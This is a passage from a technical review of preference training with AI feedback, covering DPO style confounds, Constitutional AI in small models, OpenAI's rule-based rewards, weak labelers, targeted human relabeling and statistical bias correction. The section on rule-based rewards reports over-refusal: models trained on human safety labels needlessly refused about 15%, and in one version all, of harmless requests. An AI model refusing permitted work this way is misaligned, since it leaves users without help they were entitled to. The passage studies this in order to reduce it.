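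They blame habits of style. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. A classifier that looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time, and DPO can teach a model to write bullet points instead of better answers. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it contains the same difference in formatting. Constitutional revisions may carry a similar risk, since their prompts all ask for the same kind of rewrite and the revisions may share a polite, objecting tone that the originals lack.

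Curci and colleagues changed both the number of models and the use of a judge at the same time. Adding models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the policies they tested. The AI judge's labels may account for the rest of the recovery, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

Recent open training recipes still include a preference step. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports that DPO raised the 32B reasoning model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6, and one coding score from 75.8 to 81.9. The model's safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3, so a preference step that improves an assistant's general answers may not also make it safer.

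*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) adapted Constitutional AI to give assistants a particular personality. A stronger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and generates the chosen answers, while the student generates the rejected ones without seeing it. The paper accurately calls this stage distillation. As in the Hugging Face recipe, no judge compares the two answers, so the results provide little evidence about AI labelers.

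### Constitutional AI in small models

Bai and colleagues' largest models had 52 billion parameters, and a smaller model might be too weak to correct itself. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the procedure on Llama 3-8B. After basic instruction training, the model critiqued and revised its answers to Anthropic's red-team prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Zhang then trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

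On HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The abstract wrongly attributes this result to MT-Bench. The MT-Bench average fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the second-turn score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. The final model also got stuck repeating cheerful goodbyes at the end of an answer. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had learned to imitate.

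Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability that small models lack, but testing one model size can't establish that. The model also wasn't improving entirely by itself, since GPT-4o was the judge. Hugging Face's 7B model showed no comparable loss of helpfulness. This may be partly because Hugging Face, like Bai and colleagues, mixed ordinary helpful answers into the SFT data, whereas Zhang describes fine-tuning on revisions alone. Zhang compares the model before and after the whole procedure, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety gain came from the revisions and how much from GPT-4o's labels.

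Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, tried to fix the repetition by cleaning the data. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, loops and cut-off sentences from the revisions before SFT, and from the paired answers before GPT-4o judged them. It was instructed not to change an answer's meaning or whether it helped or refused. During DPO, the share of pairs on which the model favored the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%, and its entropy, a measure of how varied its predictions are, fell only slightly.

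These training curves are weak evidence that the repetition problem is gone. Repetition appears when a model writes freely, and Zhang notes that the new curves resemble the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, which produced a model that repeated itself. Zhang had not yet run the planned held-out tests of helpfulness, attack success and repetition.

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, March 2025) examined self-critique alone, without training or preference labels. Chacón Menke and Phan suppressed refusals in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters using abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activations. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, critiqued its answers and rewrote them.

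The two Llama-based models improved most. The better one, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, eliminated harmful content in several categories. Ordinary Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but added a warning and kept the dangerous material. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

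Part of this difference may come from the abliteration. It cut Qwen's score on a test of commonsense morality from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, but hardly changed the Llama models' scores. Afterward, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, but still scored 82% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. An AI labeler also answers a multiple-choice question, so a model that writes poor critiques could still be a usable labeler. Chacón Menke and Phan did not test the models as labelers.

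## Later comparisons with human-labelled baselines, 2024-2026

Since Google's study, several teams have trained one model on human labels and another on labels that came at least partly from AI. Most also changed something else, such as how precise the instructions were or how much the AI labeler had already learned from people. Their results are therefore better evidence of how few human labels a developer can manage with than of whether AI labels can replace human ones.

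### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI criticized both AI and human labeling in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They argued that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI labeler to decide what counts as harmful, while a company that deploys a chatbot needs detailed control over what the chatbot refuses and in what tone. They also argued that human raters fall back on their own views when their instructions lack detail. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

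The team split a written safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology", "it criticizes the user" or "it complies with the request". Rules then rank responses by which propositions are true of them. If someone asks for help with a crime, the best response apologizes briefly and declines, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response with the forbidden content ranks last. If a request touches on a dangerous subject but is harmless, the best response complies.

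During reinforcement learning, a grader model reads each response $c$ to a prompt $p$ and estimates the probability $\phi_i(p,c)$ that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues add a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{tot}(p,c) = R_{rm}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{rm}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels, so AI feedback replaces human labels only on safety, as in Constitutional AI. The sum has 18 to 23 terms, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse firmly or decline gently. A few terms are probabilities of whole categories, such as "ideal", rather than of single propositions.

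To set the weights, the team had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which $c_a$ should outrank $c_b$, they minimized

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{tot}(p,c_b) - R_{tot}(p,c_a)\big)$$

which reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. A lead of 0.4 leaves a loss of 0.6. The only human safety labels were the researchers' own judgments of 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's prompts. On those responses, the grader's average accuracy rose with its size from 44%, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, through 68% and 75% to 94% for a model about as large as GPT-4. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests, while their safety stayed about the same.

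The annotators for the human baseline had worked with similar instructions for several months. They sampled four responses to each safety prompt, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and chose or wrote an ideal response for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data, and the rest concerned helpfulness.

Researchers on the team then judged the finished models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table.

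| Model | No unsafe content | No refusal of harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it lost on F1 because it refused about 15% of harmless requests. It even scored below the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, largely because of how the metric is calculated. The safety rate covers responses to all the prompts, about four-fifths of which were harmless, so a model with weak safeguards still scores well. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels. A developer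 who cares more about harmful answers than about needless refusals might choose the human-labeled model.

### AI labels or better instructions?

This baseline is fairer than the one in Constitutional AI because the human raters and the grader worked from the same policy. Unlike the Google study, the experiment also measured needless refusals. But the two versions were trained on different SFT answers, and the human ratings were used to train a reward model, while the grader's answers went directly into the reward.

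The mix of examples in the human data seems to have mattered a great deal. The first model trained on that data refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the small number of badly rated refusals. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with one, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. They replaced one response to each harmless prompt with a stock refusal and trained a second model, which is the baseline in the table. The same annotators rated the responses for both models. Changing the mix reduced refusals of harmless requests from 100% to about 15%, so a better mix might remove more of the remaining gap.

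The experiment mostly supports using precise instructions and direct scoring instead of labels that a reward model has to generalize from. It gives little reason to think that the grader judges better than people, since its accuracy only measures how often it agrees with the researchers. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would have needed people to answer the same yes-or-no questions, or a model to give the same 1-to-7 ratings. As with Google's direct scoring, the AI grader's clear advantage is the number of responses it can grade.

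Combining the two kinds of feedback also helped. In a smaller model, adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

### Labelers that learn from human labels

The AI labelers in the Google study followed a prompt. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained theirs on human labels instead. They split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, about 100,000 training pairs, into two parts. On one part they trained OPT-125M, a tiny model with 125 million parameters, using SFT and then DPO. They used its DPO reward to label the other part:

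$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

A response scores well if DPO made it more probable than it was after SFT, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is labelled as preferred. The human-label arm used the same pairs with their original labels, and the same kind of policy and training method.

The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Yet a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on its labels averaged 4.81 on a separate reward model's scale over five random splits of the data, against 4.67 for the policy trained on human labels. Given the reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14, that difference is too small to count as a win. GPT-4 also judged the AI-label and human-label versions about equal for five different policies, though on only 100 prompts each. On Reddit summaries, the AI-label policies scored slightly higher at all four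 sizes tested. No people judged the policies, so the study shows a tie only according to automatic judges.

Tao and Li looked at the disagreements to explain the result. Where the small model and the human rater agreed, the outside reward model's scores for the two replies differed by 2.27 points on average. Where they disagreed, it scored the human's choice only 0.36 points higher on average, and in 44% of cases it scored the small model's choice higher. In one of these cases, a user asked which vegetables were healthiest. The human rater chose a reply that only asked what the user meant, and the small model chose one that named kale and broccoli. The small average gap in the disagreements supports the earlier explanation for Google's smallest labeler, whose mistakes probably also fell mostly on pairs of similar quality.

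Larger labelers trained the same way, with up to 8 billion parameters, did about as well as the small one, and GPT-4 with only a prompt sometimes did worse. Sharma and colleagues had found large gains from a stronger critic, but their critic was stronger than the model that wrote the SFT answers. Here the small labeler had an advantage over GPT-4 because it had learned from the same crowdworkers whose preferences it was predicting.

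OPT-125M is in effect a small reward model, and ordinary RLHF also uses a reward model to extend human judgments to new responses. The study therefore supports using fewer human labels rather than none. The saving could still be large, because results stayed close to those of full human labeling when the labeler was trained on only a sixteenth of the data, or roughly 6,000 pairs.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, cut the number of original labels to 500. They fed the labeled responses to a language model, recorded its internal activations, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe then labeled up to 50,000 more pairs. In most settings, models trained on the probe's labels remained competitive with otherwise identical models trained on 50 to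 100 times as many original labels as the probe used, and they consistently beat models trained directly on the same 500. A language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged the outputs, so this is weaker evidence than the human ratings in the Google study.

Their tests of prompted labelers are more informative. On Anthropic's data, five models of up to 14 billion parameters agreed with the human labels 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe reached 57-62%. The largest of the five reached 71% on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, so it predicted another model's preferences much better than the crowdworkers'. PaLM 2 Large had reached about 70% on Anthropic's data, but with separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a single rubric may work badly on data that mixes the two.

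Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a pretrained model, preferred and rejected responses produced clearly different average activations. After the usual assistant training, the difference shrank or disappeared. The researchers take this as a sign that such assistants make poor labelers for people whose preferences differ from those used in training.

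### Choosing which pairs people label

Lee and colleagues gained nothing by pooling human and AI labels for the same pairs. A more promising approach is to use AI labels for most pairs and have people check the ones the AI probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested this approach against both AI-only and human-only labels.

GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The team ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the label it was trained on. Strong support suggests an easy pair with a correct label. Pairs near the bottom of the ranking are more likely to have wrong labels, so people relabel a batch of them, and the team reverses the labels at the very bottom. The next reward model trains on the AI labels that look reliable and on several copies of the human corrections, which gives the corrections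 more weight. After a few rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. People label 6-7% of the pairs.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred each policy's responses to those of the SFT model.

| Labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, with random pairs relabeled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
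| AI, with targeted pairs relabeled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

For summaries, GPT-4o's labels did nearly as well as human ones, as in the Google study. For dialogue, they brought no improvement over SFT, whereas Google's AI labels had matched human ones on helpfulness. This may be because Google had tested its prompts on thousands of human-labeled examples, while Xu and colleagues deliberately did little prompt tuning. They limited it because a company that trains models for customers may not be allowed to see all of the customers' data.

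Targeted relabeling clearly beat random relabeling with the same number of human labels. The resulting policy also did slightly better than the one trained only on human labels, which the team attributes to leaving out noisy labels. Without human corrections, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs stayed at its initial 75% or so over repeated rounds of training, but with them it reached about 90%. That is surprisingly high for data as noisy as Anthropic's, so the human labels in this experiment may be cleaner than the raw ones.

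Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used people and models together on a much larger scale to build a collection of 40 million preference pairs. In an early round, human checking of the new pairs raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Showing the AI labelers similar pairs that people had already verified raised the score by 0.9 points more than unguided AI labeling did.

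A second test suggests that human judgment alone does not explain the gain. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point spread the team had accepted between its test datasets. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had model-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants and had to follow a strict protocol. The most helpful "human" labels were therefore partly the work of AI tools, although a person made each final decision. As with OpenAI's rules, the instructions and the procedure seem to matter at least as much as who does the labeling. However, these scores measure reward models, and Liu and colleagues warn that a better score on a popular benchmark does not necessarily carry over to other tests.

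### Correcting a biased labeler

Another way to combine human and AI labels is to measure the AI labeler's bias on a small sample of human labels and subtract it. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write $g$ for the human comparison probability $P_{human}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ and $\tilde g$ for its AI counterpart. The AI labeler is biased wherever $\tilde g \neq g$. Collecting more AI labels makes the estimate of $\tilde g$ more precise but does not reduce this bias.

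Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI labeler prefers the longer answer in 70% of a million pairs. On 1,000 similar pairs, the AI labeler prefers the longer answer 71% of the time and people prefer it 56% of the time. The labeler's estimated bias toward length is therefore 15 points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected figure of 55% for the million pairs.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss $\ell$. They compute the average loss on the $N$ pairs with AI labels $\hat z$. On the $n$ pairs with human labels $z$, they also collect AI labels, and compute the loss both ways. The difference estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss, and they subtract it:

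$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi;\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j) - \ell(\pi;z_j)\big]$$

If the two labels for a pair agree, the bracket is zero, so only disagreements contribute to the correction. The weight $w_j$ adjusts for when different models wrote the responses in the two datasets, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both. In the team's error bound, the part from the human sample grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the two labels disagree. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep that part of the error the same.

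The main experiments simulated AI labels by reversing 40% of existing preference labels at random, then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, provided the AI labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, provided labels in place of a human. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The table shows win rates against reference responses, with the policies sampled at low randomness.

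| Test | SFT | DPO, mixed labels | DPO, corrected | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% reversed | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% reversed | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as labeler | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed labels and all true labels when the errors were random, and about 60% when they came from a real model. The second result is more relevant because the method is meant for labelers that lean consistently one way, and random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. Even in that test, another language model supplied the "human" labels and also judged the finished policies. Xia and colleagues did not report a policy trained with DPO on only the true labels, which made up a fifth of the total, so their results do not show how much the AI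 labels contributed.

The correction also depends on which pairs people label. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to the same kind of correction in model evaluation, explains that the AI judge can be biased, but the human sample has to be random and the human labels good. Microsoft's method deliberately sends people the pairs that the AI probably got wrong. A developer who used those pairs to estimate the AI's overall bias would exaggerate it. An accurate estimate would need either a separate random sample or weights that account for the selection.
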